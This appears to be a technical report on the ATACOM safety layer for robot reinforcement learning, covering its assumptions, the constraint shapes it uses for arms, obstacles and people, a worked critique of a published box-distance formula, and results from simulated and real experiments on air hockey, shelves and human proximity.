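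### The finite control rate

Under this bound, doubling λ halves the permitted violation. In continuous time, λ can be raised without limit to make the robot safer, but a real layer holds each command for a time Δt, which limits how far this works.

Suppose that a robot is past a flat limit by an amount k. The layer commands a return speed of λk, and after one control step the violation is

k_new = (1 − λΔt)k.

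At 60 steps per second, λ = 10 removes a sixth of the violation per step, and λ = 60 removes all of it in one step. λ = 180 overshoots, moving the robot into the safe set by twice the original violation. With a single wall, this only makes the motion jerky, because the correction switches off inside the safe set. In a narrow gap, the robot could hit the other side. With an equality constraint, the correction acts on both sides, so each overshoot would be twice as large as the last.

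A high λ also amplifies sensor noise. At λ = 100, a one-millimetre error in a position reading can produce a command of 0.1 metres per second. At the same λ, a real violation of two centimetres requires a return speed of 2 metres per second, which many arms can't reach.

In 2021, Liu and colleagues varied the layer's time step in a simulated air hockey task that included an equality constraint. The robot learned to hit the puck with steps of 0.004 seconds or less, but at 0.02 seconds the correction dominated the command and the robot learned poorly.

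Control barrier functions, a related method covered in *Advances in the Theory of Control Barrier Functions* (2023), have the same difficulty. They keep a robot safe by limiting how quickly it may approach the boundary, but meeting this continuous-time condition only when the controller updates isn't enough to prove safety between updates.

One remedy is to treat the error from holding a command as a disturbance. *Preventing Inactive CBF Safety Filters Caused by Invalid Relative Degree Assumptions* (2024) presents a theorem that the safe set remains invariant if this error stays below a bound. Keeping a larger margin from the true limit allows a larger error. But the theorem assumes that the controller's output varies gradually with the state, which the paper describes as restrictive in practice.

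Applying this approach to ATACOM also shows why a higher λ is not always better. A held correction is out of date by λ times the change in c since the last update, so raising λ increases both the disturbance ω and the denominator of the bound. Liu and colleagues list the continuous-time derivation as a limitation of the method and leave a discrete-time version to future work.

### A known model and smooth constraints

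ATACOM needs the functions f and G for everything the robot controls directly, and velocity estimates for everything else that moves. In 2021, Liu and colleagues wrote that most real-world applications don't meet their requirement of a sufficiently accurate model or a good tracking controller. The later theorem on disturbances relaxes this requirement, but only to the extent that the error can be quantified. The guarantee that Magliano and colleagues state for their 2026 version still assumes a perfect model and perfect constraints.

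An error in G is harder to bound than a steady push because it grows with the command. If an arm delivers only 90% of each requested velocity, the error rises from 0.01 m/s at a command of 0.1 m/s to 0.1 m/s at a command of 1 m/s. Bounding ω therefore also requires bounding the commands.

The constraint functions must have continuous first derivatives. The distance to the nearest of two pillars does not, because its gradient jumps halfway between them, where the nearest pillar changes. Writing one constraint per pillar avoids this. Liu and colleagues argue that differentiable approximations, such as neural networks, can represent the vast majority of constraints that a robot needs. The guarantee then applies to the approximation, so any difference between it and the real object adds to the bound above.

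### Enough independent directions

At the boundary, the robot must be able to control every active constraint, meaning every constraint whose value is zero. Liu and colleagues require the gradients of the active constraints with respect to the command to be linearly independent, so there cannot be more active constraints than command inputs.

Magliano and colleagues consider the assumption less restrictive than it looks, because constraints with some margin left don't count. The assumption therefore allows their air hockey arm to have 21 constraints with only seven joint velocities. In many practical cases, they say, the requirement comes down to counting active constraints.

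Having as many inputs as active constraints isn't always enough, though. A point robot on a floor has two velocity inputs. In the corner of a room, two constraints are active, and their gradients point in different directions, so the robot can control both. If two parallel walls close in until they touch the robot from both sides, two constraints are again active, but their gradients are opposite, so the robot can't move away from one wall without moving into the other.

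### A point where the correction vanishes

The theorem allows recovery only from a region around the manifold because the gradient of a constraint can vanish outside the safe set. Liu and colleagues illustrate this with

k(s) = 1 − s².

This could describe a robot on a line that must stay at least one metre from an obstacle at s = 0. The safe set consists of s ≤ −1 and s ≥ 1. At s = 0, k is 1, so the robot is well past the limit. But the derivative of k, −2s, is zero there, so a tiny step left or right leaves k unchanged to first order, and the formula gives no direction for a correction. The robot stays where it is unless the nominal action moves it.

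The point (s, μ) = (0, 0) is a singular point. In general, the singular set contains the points where μ = 0 and c is not zero, but Jᵀc is. The region of attraction has to exclude this set. In the example, V is ½ at the singular point, so the theorem covers starting points with V below ½. (The paper gives V = 1 here, apparently without the factor ½.)

That includes points extremely close to the middle, but recovery from them is unrealistic. To reduce k at the prescribed rate, the robot would have to move at λ(1 − s²)/(2s). With λ = 10, this is about 0.1 metres per second at s = 0.99, 7.5 at s = 0.5, and 500 at s = 0.01. Rewriting the constraint as 1 − |s| keeps the required speed below 10 metres per second, but this function isn't differentiable at s = 0.

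Real arms have similar points. For example, when an arm is stretched straight up past a height limit, a small turn of any joint barely changes the height of the hand. These points matter when someone switches the layer on in an unsafe pose, or when a large disturbance pushes the robot far past a limit. They don't affect invariance for a robot that starts in the safe set and stays there.

### When no safe action exists

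Independent gradients ensure that the equations have a solution, but not that the motors can carry it out. If a wall approaches at 1 metre per second and the robot's top speed is 0.5 metres per second, the drift compensation near the wall requires a speed of almost 1 metre per second, which the motors can't deliver, and the wall hits the robot. The theorem excludes this case by assuming that a suitable command within the actuator limits exists throughout the region it covers.

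The formula for ATACOM's controller has no term for actuator limits. The 2021 algorithm clipped the calculated acceleration to the permitted range before sending it to the robot. This protects the motors, but the clipped command may no longer satisfy the safety equation. Liu and colleagues write that assuming a feasible action exists requires carefully designed constraints, and that how to account for actuator limits in those constraints is still an open problem.

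When the safety equations have no solution, the controller still outputs a command, because the pseudoinverse gives the least-squares solution, which minimises the sum of the squared errors in those equations. Liu and colleagues present this as an advantage over filters that solve an optimisation problem at every step, which return no solution if the constraints conflict.

Suppose the two closing walls both touch the robot, with the right one moving in at 0.3 metres per second and the left one at 0.1. No velocity satisfies both constraints. The least-squares compromise moves the robot left at 0.1 metres per second, so both violations grow at 0.2 metres per second. An equal split may be reasonable for two identical walls, but the formula would also split the violation equally between a person and a foam cushion, because it gives every constraint equal weight unless someone rescales them.

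The small tolerance that the algorithm adds to the slack doesn't change this. With a tolerance of 10⁻⁶ and β = 10, the equations have an exact solution, but its virtual commands are about −20,000, and the proof requires them to be bounded. The robot's own velocity is practically the same as before.

### Robots that accept accelerations

The wall example assumed that the robot accepts velocity commands. Many robots accept accelerations or torques instead, and for them a limit on position alone fails. *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Dynamic High-Dimensional Robotic Tasks* (2022) describes the extension to such robots as easy, adding the velocities to the state and defining f and G accordingly. The 2024 paper by Liu and colleagues shows that this isn't sufficient for a constraint that depends only on position.

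The point robot in front of the wall now has position x and velocity v as its state, and the command u is an acceleration. The constraint is still k = x. An acceleration changes the velocity immediately but the position only later, through the velocity. The command therefore has no immediate effect on k, so J_k G = 0. The independence assumption fails at the wall because the gradient with respect to the command is zero there.

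The robot hits the wall just as it would without the safety layer. Before the wall, J is (0, α), so the tangential term can act only along the acceleration, and the layer passes the nominal acceleration on unchanged. It assigns the whole drift to the slack by setting u_μ = −v/α, whose magnitude grows without bound as α goes to zero.

The repair is to limit the velocity along with the position. Liu and colleagues replace the constraint with

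k*(s, ds/dt) = ζ(k(s)) + dk/dt ≤ 0,

where ζ is an increasing function with ζ(0) = 0. With ζ(k) = 5k, the wall constraint becomes 5x + v ≤ 0, so the robot's speed towards the wall, in metres per second, can be at most five times its distance in metres. That allows 0.5 metres per second at 10 centimetres and 0.05 at one centimetre. If the robot starts on the safe side and obeys this rule, its distance to the wall can't shrink faster than e^(−5t), so it never reaches the wall. The acceleration changes v directly, so the gradient of k* with respect to the command is 1 and the theorem applies again.

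The 2021 version already contained a rule of this form, which Liu and colleagues called a viability constraint. The original constraint k now needs continuous second derivatives, because k* contains its first derivative. This excludes some previously acceptable shapes, such as a box. The distance to a box has a continuous gradient outside it, but the second derivative jumps where the nearest point moves from a face to an edge.

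The modified constraint guarantees safety only if the motors can brake hard enough. A robot approaching at 1 metre per second reaches the speed limit 20 centimetres from the wall, where it must brake at 5 metres per second squared. If the motors can brake at only 3 metres per second squared, the robot violates the constraint and the theorem no longer applies, although full braking would still stop this robot about 3 centimetres before the wall. With ζ(k) = 3k, the required braking would be within the motors' limit, but the robot would have to start braking at least 33 centimetres away, even though its shortest stopping distance is 17 centimetres.

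### Safe now, but heading for a dead end

The 2024 paper repeats the warning from 2021 that ATACOM doesn't account for long-term safety. The theorem assumes that a feasible action exists at every state in its region. Under that assumption, keeping the robot safe at each moment is enough to keep it safe at all later times, but ATACOM doesn't check whether the robot is moving towards a state where no feasible action exists.

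Suppose a robot is in a corridor that ends in a wall. A cart as wide as the corridor is rolling towards it from behind, and the only side door is between the robot and the wall. The policy drives the robot past the door while the cart is still ten metres away, so every constraint has a large margin and the layer doesn't intervene. Once the cart has passed the door too, the robot can't escape. The layer will keep it away from both the cart and the wall for as long as possible, and then spread the violation across both constraints.

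Günster and colleagues distinguish safe states from feasible ones. A state s is safe if k(s) ≤ 0. It is feasible under a given policy if k stays at or below zero at every future step when the robot follows that policy. In the corridor, the robot's position just past the door is safe. While the cart is still far away, that position is also feasible under a policy that turns back at once and leaves through the door, but not under one that drives on to the wall.

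A more cautious β doesn't solve this, because it only makes the robot slow down earlier in front of the obstacles. The constraint itself has to become positive while the robot can still escape. Liu and colleagues suggest reachability analysis, which calculates the states from which a robot can still avoid a collision, while Günster and colleagues learn a long-term constraint from data.

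## How are robots, obstacles and people turned into constraints?

ATACOM's guarantee covers only the constraint functions, so they must accurately describe the arm, its surroundings and the people nearby. They must also be simple enough for the layer to evaluate dozens of times a second.

### Joint limits

Joint limits need no approximation. Liu and colleagues wrote one constraint for each end of each joint's range, so a seven-joint arm has 14. Tölle and colleagues cover both ends of a joint's range with one normalised quadratic, k = ((q − q̄)/Δq)² − 1. Their air hockey layer has 14 constraints in total, compared with 21 in the 2024 version.

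Dividing by the half-width Δq makes k dimensionless, so the zone in which a joint slows down grows with its range. For example, with the exponential slack function and β = 10, a joint moving towards its limit from 0.1 radians away is allowed 87% of its commanded speed if the half-width is 2 radians, but more than 99% if it is 0.5 radians.

### Covering the arm with spheres

Limits on where the arm may be in the room take more work, because the layer commands joints and the limits concern positions. Forward kinematics connects the two by calculating the position x(q) of any point on the arm from the joint angles q. The chain rule then gives the gradient:

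J_k = (∂k/∂x)(∂x/∂q).

Turning the wrist doesn't move the elbow, so a height limit on the elbow has zero entries for the wrist joints and doesn't slow them.

Tölle and colleagues place spheres over critical parts of the Franka arm. For a sphere with centre x and radius r, the workspace constraints along each of the three axes are

x_min − x + r ≤ 0 and x − x_max + r ≤ 0.

These six constraints keep the whole sphere inside a rectangular region. Cameras and other equipment can then stand safely outside it.

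The constraints are exact for the spheres, which only approximate the arm. Suppose a link is a cylinder 30 centimetres long with a radius of 6 centimetres, and equal spheres along its axis must enclose it completely. Simple geometry gives the following sphere sizes.

| Spheres | Radius needed | Excess beyond the link's side | Workspace constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.2 cm | 10.2 cm | 6 |
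| 3 | 7.8 cm | 1.8 cm | 18 |
| 6 | 6.5 cm | 0.5 cm | 36 |

With a single sphere, the layer would stop the link about 10 centimetres above a table, too high for the hand to pick up a strawberry. Smaller spheres with gaps between them would let the arm get closer but leave the parts in the gaps unprotected.

Spheres also serve to keep the arm from hitting itself. For two spheres on different links, the natural constraint is

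k = rᵢ + rⱼ − ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖,

which is positive when they overlap. The number of pairs grows quickly: 20 spheres form 190 pairs, although an engineer can leave out neighbours that always touch. Tölle and colleagues describe self-collision constraints of this kind, but their list for the Franka tests contains only workspace, box and joint constraints.

These methods handle large numbers of constraints by computing them in parallel, which works well for the functions and their gradients because they don't depend on each other. The matrix J is harder to split up because every constraint adds both a row and a column. With standard dense routines, finding the basis takes roughly eight times as much computation when an already large number of constraints doubles.

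### Boxes from camera images

Someone can measure a table once and enter its height by hand, but the objects on it change from run to run. In their first paper, in March 2025, Tölle and colleagues specified the constraints in advance. Their May paper adds a pipeline that builds boxes around objects from camera images:

1. SAM2, a model that divides images into objects, marks the pixels that belong to each object in each view.
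2. Depth measurements give the distance Z from the camera to the surface at each marked pixel. The pinhole camera equations, X = (u − u₀)Z/f and Y = (v − v₀)Z/f, convert the pixel's coordinates (u, v) into a position in space. Here f is the focal length in pixels and (u₀, v₀) is the centre of the image.
3. The pipeline fits the smallest box around the resulting points. The box can have any orientation, so a carton that stands at an angle doesn't need an oversized one.
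4. The safety layer calculates the distance between each sphere on the arm and each box.

Tölle and colleagues call the pipeline semi-automated because they drew bounding boxes themselves to make sure they were reliable in every evaluation run. The paper doesn't make clear whether they drew the final 3D boxes or drew rectangles in the images to show SAM2 where to look. The second reading fits their suggestion to automate the step with detectors that find objects in images from a written description. Either way, a person checked where the obstacles were, so the tests don't show how often an automatic version would miss one.

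Several errors could arise without that person. If a mask extends slightly past the edge of a can, it includes pixels of the table behind, and the smallest box stretches to fit them. This wastes space but is safe. If one object partly hides another, the pipeline gets no points from the hidden part and makes the box too small. Tölle and colleagues used several depth cameras to get proper boxes and list the need for them as a limitation. They suggest that a moving camera could replace them, and that a box may only need to be accurate on the side the robot perceives.

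Some objects also can't have a box around them. A box around the strawberry would keep the gripper from reaching it, and even the smallest box around the open container would include the space inside, where the strawberry should go. If the robot picks up a long object, it sticks out beyond the spheres on the gripper, and the layer doesn't protect it unless someone adds more spheres. Geometry alone doesn't determine which objects count as obstacles, so some researchers use language models to decide.

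### A problem in the printed box distance

Tölle and colleagues print a formula for the distance between a sphere and a box. It first expresses the sphere's centre x in coordinates that have their origin at the centre of the box and their axes along its edges. With h for the lengths of the edges, the formula is

σ = 1 − r/‖x‖, p = clip(σx, −h/2, h/2), d = ‖σx − p‖, k = −d.

The paper writes α for the factor σ. Clipping limits each coordinate to the box's extent, so p is the point of the box closest to σx. The following calculation, which checks this formula, is original to this report.

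One problem is that a distance d calculated as a norm is never negative, so every state satisfies k ≤ 0, including one in which the arm is deep inside the box. Once σx is inside the box, d stays zero for small movements in any direction, so the gradient of k is also zero. The contraction term then has no direction in which to push the arm out, and the tangential term no longer restricts the arm, so this box doesn't change the nominal action. The slope of k also jumps at the box's surface, although the same paper requires constraint functions with continuous derivatives.

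The other problem is that the formula moves the sphere's centre one radius towards the *centre of the box*. The resulting point, σx, is on the sphere's surface but usually isn't the closest one to the box. Its distance to the box can't be smaller than the true gap, so when the formula is wrong, it overstates the clearance.

The error can be large, even in a simple two-dimensional case. Suppose a flat box has half-sizes of 0.5 and 0.05 metres, and a sphere with a radius of 0.08 metres is centred above it at (0.4, 0.15). The formula moves the centre mostly sideways, to (0.325, 0.122), and gives a distance of 7.2 centimetres, but the true gap is 2 centimetres. The next table shows what happens as the sphere is lowered from 20 to 6 centimetres above the middle of the box. A negative gap means penetration.

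| Height of sphere's centre | True gap | Printed formula |
|---|---|---|
| 20 cm | 7.0 cm | 11.4 cm |
| 15 cm | 2.0 cm | 7.2 cm |
| 13 cm | 0 cm | 5.5 cm |
| 10 cm | −3.0 cm | 3.1 cm |
| 6 cm | −7.0 cm | 0 cm |

With the settings from the Franka tests (an exponential slack function and β = 10), a freely moving sphere commanded downward at 0.5 metres per second would hit this box at about 0.33 metres per second. With the true distance, it would slow almost to a stop.

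The error is much smaller for compact boxes. For a 20-centimetre cube and a 5-centimetre sphere whose centre is 5 centimetres to the side of the cube's middle, the formula gives 5.15 centimetres instead of 5. The error is largest for long or flat obstacles, such as a tray or a keyboard, when the arm approaches them near one end.

A simple repair is to leave the sphere's centre where it is and subtract the radius afterwards:

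k = r − ‖x − clip(x, −h/2, h/2)‖.

In the example, this gives −0.02 metres, which matches the true gap. The value becomes positive as soon as the sphere touches the box, and its gradient remains useful until the sphere's centre reaches the surface. To recover from deeper penetration, the layer needs a signed distance, which is negative inside the box.

The robot's software may have used a different formula from the printed one. Tölle and colleagues report no violations with the layer, which could mean either that the implementation differed or that the error was small for the obstacles used. The public code for the 2021 version of ATACOM, *rl on manifold*, predates the box constraint, so it can't show which formula was used.

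### Learned distance fields for shelves and people

Even the smallest box around a shelf includes the space between the boards, so a robot that stays outside the box can never put anything on the shelf. Six separate boxes for three boards, two sides and a back would leave the compartments open, but keeping nine points on the arm outside every box would require 54 constraints.

A signed distance field (SDF) replaces all of these boxes with one function d(p), which gives the distance from any point p to the nearest surface. *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Dynamic High-Dimensional Robotic Tasks* places nine points of interest along a moving arm and gives each one the constraint

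k = δ − d(p(q), z) ≤ 0,

where z describes the object's position and posture. The shelf then needs nine constraints instead of 54. With the constraints for the ground, self-collision and joint limits, the robot has 34.

The threshold δ has to cover the thickness of the arm, because p is only a point. If the link has a radius of 6 centimetres and δ is 10 centimetres, the remaining 4 centimetres have to cover all errors in the distance and the object's position, as well as the parts of the arm between two points.

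For complicated shapes, the function d is a neural network. In their talk slides, Liu and colleagues compare this with simple shapes such as spheres and cylinders, which are easy to compute and give sensible distances everywhere but handle complex geometry poorly. Neural networks can represent complex shapes well close to the surface but extrapolate badly to points far from it. This is a problem for ATACOM because it uses the distance to start slowing the robot well before contact.

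Regularized Deep Signed Distance Fields (ReDSDF) are designed to combine both advantages. Earlier networks such as DeepSDF focused on reproducing an object's surface. ReDSDF's training also builds in an approximation of how distance behaves farther away, where the object's exact shape matters less. In a master's thesis at Darmstadt, Zhang (2022) describes the result as a single function that gives smooth distances at any scale, for static and moving objects.

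The network can also represent a person by taking their posture as an input, so the same network can give the distance to someone standing upright or reaching across a table. For the simulated training, the researchers recorded about 18,000 data points of a person moving near a table and converted them to SMPL, a standard model of the human body. SMPL describes only the body, so a knife or a hot pan in the person's hand would need its own constraint.

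A smooth network also rounds off the jumps in the gradient of the exact distance, for instance halfway between two boards of a shelf. This introduces some error, which training doesn't bound.

Networks are also slower than formulas for spheres and boxes. In each control cycle, the layer has to evaluate each object's network and its gradient at every point on the arm. The 2022 paper warns that computation can become a problem with several networks. It also states that safety requires perfect perception, for instance from motion capture, which tracks a person or object with fixed cameras. Tölle and colleagues chose ordinary depth cameras because motion capture would restrict their method to laboratories.

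### Obstacles that move

To account for moving obstacles, Liu and colleagues split the state into a part q that the robot controls directly and a part z that it doesn't, such as the position of a person. The drift becomes

ψ = J_q f + J_z dz/dt,

where J_q and J_z contain the rates at which k changes with q and z.

For a constraint that keeps a point robot at least δ away from an obstacle, k = δ − ‖q − z‖, the drift ψ is the speed at which the obstacle approaches. If a hand moves straight towards the robot at 0.8 metres per second, ψ is 0.8. If the hand moves at 60 degrees to that line, ψ is 0.4, and if it moves at right angles to it, ψ is zero. With a learned distance field, z includes the person's joint angles, so the drift also accounts for someone who stands still and stretches out an arm.

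The layer usually has to estimate velocity from successive positions. If it takes 60 readings a second, each with an independent error of 1 millimetre, the velocity calculated from two consecutive readings has an error of about 8.5 centimetres per second. Averaging over more readings reduces the noise but makes the estimate lag when the person speeds up. Liu and colleagues suggest using either simple differences or a state observer, an algorithm that combines measurements with a motion model.

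Mobile robots add a difficulty, because many of them can't move sideways. In the 2022 paper, the model for a robot with two driven wheels is

dx/dt = v cos θ, dy/dt = v sin θ, dθ/dt = ω,

where θ is the heading and the commands are the forward speed v and the turning rate ω. If a person walks into the robot exactly from the side, driving forwards or backwards doesn't change the distance at first, and neither does turning on the spot. With a constraint on the robot's centre alone, J_k G is then zero, so the independence assumption fails if this happens at the limit. An engineer can reduce the problem by adding constraints for points in front of and behind the axle, which do move sideways when the robot turns.

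### Keeping a tool on a surface or a cup upright

Some tasks require a quantity to stay at a fixed value instead of below a limit. To wipe a table, for instance, the tool's height has to equal the table's height: l(q) = z_tool(q) − z_table = 0. Liu and colleagues add such equality constraints without a slack variable:

c = (k + μ, l) and J = [J_k G, A; J_l G, 0],

where the semicolon separates the rows for inequalities from those for equalities. The zero means that no virtual command can balance a change in l. Each equality constraint therefore removes one direction of motion everywhere, whereas an inequality only does so at its limit. The rows of J_l G have to be independent throughout the region that the theorem covers, and there must be fewer equality constraints than state variables.

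To keep a cup upright, let a(q) be a vector of length one that points from the cup's base to its rim. The cup is upright if the two horizontal components are zero:

a_x(q) = 0 and a_y(q) = 0.

This leaves five free directions for a seven-joint arm. An upside-down cup also satisfies both equations, but a robot that starts with the cup upright can't turn it over without tilting it, which would violate them. If a small tilt is acceptable, the inequality cos 10° − a_z(q) ≤ 0 allows up to 10 degrees and leaves all seven directions available until the cup approaches that limit.

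The 2022 experiment in which a robot carried a cup past a person appears to have used neither version. The listed constraints prevent collisions with the table, the ground, the robot itself and the person. The hand's orientation was part of the reward, so the robot learned to hold the cup upright but was not guaranteed to do so.

An engineer can also replace an equality with two inequalities. In the air hockey layer of Tölle and colleagues, the mallet has to stay between a lower and an upper height. If this band were two centimetres high and the mallet were in the middle, the layer, with their β of 2 and exponential slack, would reduce the vertical speed of a freely moving mallet to about 1.4% of the commanded speed without affecting its horizontal speed. A narrow band therefore acts almost like an equality constraint, but avoids the problem of choosing a reference for the basis.

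### Why a sphere has no continuous tangent basis

That problem occurs even on a circle. Suppose a point robot must stay on the circle and the Procrustes method uses "right" as its reference direction. The basis vector at each point is then the tangent direction that points more to the right, which is clockwise on the upper half and anticlockwise on the lower half. The basis flips at the rightmost point, where the two halves meet. A robot with a constant positive command moves down to this point from above, crosses it, and immediately has to turn back. Using the anticlockwise direction everywhere would give a continuous basis, but a fixed reference axis can't produce it.

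By the hairy ball theorem, no choice of reference gives tangent directions that vary continuously over a whole sphere. For example, if the two directions are "east" and "north", as on a globe, "east" turns through a full circle as one walks around the north pole, and it is undefined at the pole itself. Other choices only move the problem to a different place.

To see why, suppose that a continuous basis existed. Its first column would give a tangent vector v(x) of length one at every point x of the unit sphere. Every point could then travel halfway around the sphere in the direction of its own vector, along the path

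x cos t + v(x) sin t, with t going from 0 to π.

The sphere would deform continuously until each point x reached the opposite point, −x. But sending every point to its opposite turns a right-handed pattern on the sphere into a left-handed one, as a mirror does. A continuous deformation of the sphere onto itself can't do this, so the vectors v(x) can't exist. The circle doesn't have this problem because sending every point to its opposite is a half turn.

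The theorem concerns a robot that has to stay *on* a sphere. Keeping a robot outside a sphere is an inequality constraint, and the original action axes remain a valid reference inside the safe set. The theorem also rules out a continuous basis only for the complete sphere. If a point robot polishes only the top of a dome, a continuous basis exists for the part it uses. For an arm, the relevant surface is the set of joint angles that put the tool on the sphere, and whether this set has a continuous basis depends on both the arm and the object.

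## Do the guarantees hold in simulation and on real robots?

Between 2021 and 2024, researchers tested ATACOM with policies built for a single task, such as hitting a puck or reaching into a shelf. Constraint violations were rare when the layer had an accurate model of the robot and its surroundings and the robot was fast enough to get out of the way, but more common when either condition failed.

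### A simulation with a perfect model

Liu and colleagues first tested the method in 2021, under almost ideal conditions. They simulated a point that had to move along a circle of radius 1 to a target while staying above a certain height and below a speed limit. Their experiments used a perfect dynamics model, so a poor tracking controller couldn't cause violations.

All five reinforcement learning algorithms used to train the point learned the task. The largest constraint error stayed at a few hundredths throughout training and didn't reach zero because the control rate was finite.

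### Obstacles that the robot can't outrun

In 2024, Liu and colleagues tested the layer among moving obstacles. In this setting, the layer needs each obstacle's velocity as input, and the robot needs a safe way out. A simulated point robot had to reach a target among 2, 6 or 10 obstacles. Its policy was a simple formula that steered straight for the target without accounting for the obstacles, so the layer alone had to avoid them.

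The layer received the obstacles' exact velocities, velocity estimates calculated from noisy positions, or no velocities. Without velocities, it treated every obstacle as stationary at each step. An episode was a success if the robot reached the target within the time limit without a collision. Each setting had 1,000 episodes. The table gives some of the success rates for obstacles that circled fixed points.

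| Number and top speed of obstacles | Exact velocities | Estimated | None |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, half the robot's speed | 100% | 99% | 87% |
| 10, half the robot's speed | 100% | 93% | 55% |
| 2, the robot's speed | 100% | 95% | 87% |
| 10, the robot's speed | 90% | 64% | 34% |
| 2, 1.5 times the robot's speed | 98% | 92% | 84% |
| 10, 1.5 times the robot's speed | 87% | 58% | 24% |

With ten fast obstacles, 13% of episodes failed even though the layer was given every obstacle's exact velocity. Liu and colleagues give two reasons. The robot can't outrun a faster obstacle, so it can't fully compensate for the drift. When several obstacles close in at once, there may also be no action that avoids them all. This second problem also occurred with ten obstacles that were only as fast as the robot. The safety theorem assumes that a feasible action exists, so it doesn't cover either case.

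Some of these collisions may have been avoidable. Suppose an obstacle 2 metres away heads straight for the robot at 1.5 metres per second, the robot's top speed is 1 metre per second, and the two must stay half a metre apart. The robot could clear the obstacle's path by moving sideways for half a second, and the obstacle would take one second to get too close. But ATACOM's drift compensation acts along the line between the two, so it only makes the robot back away. Backing away at top speed delays the violation to three seconds but doesn't prevent it. The robot moves sideways only if the policy commands it, and a policy that heads straight for the target may not.

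Poor velocity information reduced success more than obstacle speed alone did. With ten fast obstacles, replacing the exact velocities with estimates lowered success by another 29 percentage points, and ignoring the velocities lowered it by a further 34. Even with ten slow obstacles, which the robot could always outrun, success fell from 100% to 55% without velocity information. ATACOM's theorem on disturbances bounds how far an obstacle with an unknown velocity can intrude into the required distance, but even a small intrusion can be a collision.

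The failures also include timeouts, so the 24% success rate doesn't mean that 76% of episodes ended in a collision. With ten obstacles as fast as the robot, the average episode lasted 285 steps with exact velocities, 508 with estimated velocities and 716 without any. Some robots probably spent a long time boxed in, which Liu and colleagues mention as a weakness of the method.

Success rates also depended on how the obstacles moved. When ten fast obstacles moved randomly instead of in circles, the rates were 96%, 80% and 46%. Liu and colleagues don't explain the difference.

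### A wrong speed limit

Liu and colleagues next tested the layer with a wrong model of the robot itself. In a simulated air hockey task, a seven-joint KUKA arm learned to hit a puck into a goal under 21 constraints. They set the maximum joint speed in the layer's model to between 50% and 150% of the arm's real maximum. They trained each policy for 3 million steps and then tested it for 1,000 episodes, with five independent runs per setting.

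The higher the assumed speed, the harder the robot hit the puck and the more often it scored. But robots whose speed was overestimated generally broke more constraints than those whose speed was underestimated. An overestimate makes the layer send commands that the arm can't carry out, and the tracking controller cuts them to the real limit. An underestimate only reduces performance, because the arm can still carry out every command.

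This cut is dangerous because it can change the direction of the motion as well as its speed. Suppose one joint raises the mallet at 0.45 metres per second while another lowers it at the same rate, so its height stays constant. If the first joint can reach only two thirds of the requested speed, it raises the mallet at 0.3 metres per second, and the mallet sinks at 0.15 metres per second. A mallet one centimetre above its lower limit would cross it in less than a tenth of a second. An engineer who isn't sure of a robot's top speed should therefore enter a low estimate.

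Even with the correct speed limit, the robot broke at least one constraint in 0.1% of the training episodes. Liu and colleagues attribute these violations mainly to the control rate of 50 steps per second and to the controller's tracking error. The violations don't contradict the theorem, which assumes continuous control and an exact model, but every real robot has a limited control rate and some tracking error. The violation rate is low for a robot that is learning by trying random actions. It counts only episodes, so it doesn't show how far past a limit the robot went.

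### A day of learning on a real air hockey table

Liu and colleagues also had a KUKA arm learn at a real air hockey table. They first trained a policy in simulation, where it scored in 87% of attempts. On the real table, the same policy scored in 12%. It still hit the puck hard, but scoring requires precise aim, and the real arm and puck moved slightly differently than in the simulator.

The policy then continued learning on the real table for 3,000 episodes, which took about 24 hours. A second robot with a vacuum gripper put the puck back after each attempt. For the first 100 episodes, the researchers kept the policy fixed and only collected data to retrain the value function, the part of the learning algorithm that predicts future reward, because its predictions from simulation were not accurate on the real table. Every 500 episodes, they tested the policy on 100 attempts with the puck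 in different places.

| | Success rate | Average puck speed |
|---|---|---|
| Policy trained only in simulation | 12% | 0.97 m/s |
| Same policy after 3,000 real episodes | 71% | 0.97 m/s |
| Planning baseline | 30% | 1.23 m/s |

The policy scored less often after 500 episodes than at the start, but later improved. With 100 attempts per test, a measured rate of 71% is compatible with a true rate between about 61% and 79%, so the final improvement is too large to be explained by chance.

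The baseline was the group's own planning method, which calculates a hitting motion from a model and doesn't learn. It did particularly badly on the right side of the table, where uneven airflow pushed the puck off course, whereas the learned policy adapted to the airflow. The comparison isn't quite even, because the planner aimed for maximum speed, while the policy's reward included only a small bonus for speed.

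The largest constraint violation during the tests stayed close to zero. Liu and colleagues don't report a comparable figure for the episodes between the tests, when the policy was exploring. The robot completed 3,000 of these episodes, which suggests that exploration did no serious damage, though small violations may have occurred. The experiment also followed only one policy on one table, and that policy had already trained with ATACOM in simulation. A policy that started from scratch would explore more wildly, and Liu and colleagues estimate that training one on the real table would take more than 100 hours.

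### Shelves, another robot and a person

*Safe Reinforcement Learning of Dynamic High-Dimensional Robotic Tasks* (2022) used more complicated shapes. In simulation, TIAGo++, a wheeled robot with arms, had to reach targets above a table and inside a shelf. The paper compared ATACOM with an ordinary learning algorithm and with SafeLayer, an earlier filter that corrects an action only when it would violate a constraint. It also combined ATACOM with a simple formula that pulls the hand straight towards the target. Each learning method trained for 2 million steps, with 25 runs per task.

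The policies trained with ATACOM did best on both tasks. The simple formula with ATACOM often got stuck because the straight path led into a joint limit or part of the shelf. ATACOM could stop the arm from hitting the shelf but couldn't find a way around it.

In a third simulated task, TIAGo++ had to drive across a room while another robot drove around without reacting to it. TIAGo++ can't move sideways, so the assumption that the robot can always change its distance to an obstacle may not always hold. ATACOM still led to far fewer collisions than the methods without it. SafeLayer did much worse than in the static tasks, because the other robot was often too close by the time it corrected an action. This time, the simple formula with ATACOM did better than the learned policy, because the moving obstacle never blocked the way for long.

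In the hardest task, TIAGo++ had to carry a cup to a target while a simulated person, animated from recordings of a real one, moved around the same table and ignored the robot. The robot averaged 9.2 collisions in 2 million training steps, with a standard deviation of 8.1, so some runs had far more than others. If this task ran at 30 steps per second, as the table and shelf tasks did, that is about one collision every two hours. That rate is low for a robot that is still learning, but it would be unacceptable next to a real person.

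The trained policy also spilled the cup in an average of 4 episodes over 10,000 test steps. If the episodes had 500 steps, as in the table and shelf tasks, that was one episode in five. The spills weren't a failure of the layer, which had no constraint on the cup's tilt.

The group then moved the trained policies to a real TIAGo++ and ran 25 trials with a bookcase and 25 with a person.

| | Real bookcase | Real person |
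|---|---|---|
| Task | Reach two objects in turn | Carry a cup past a person looking at a phone |
| Success | 90% for each object | 96% |
| Collisions | 0 | 0 |
| Other results | Average final error 3.8 and 4.7 cm | Average minimum distance 18.5 cm |

The researchers filled the cup with granulated sugar instead of water and counted any spill as a failure. They describe the policy in the bookcase trials as 100% safe. It had no collisions in 25 attempts, but the true collision rate could still be as high as about 11%, at the 95% confidence level.

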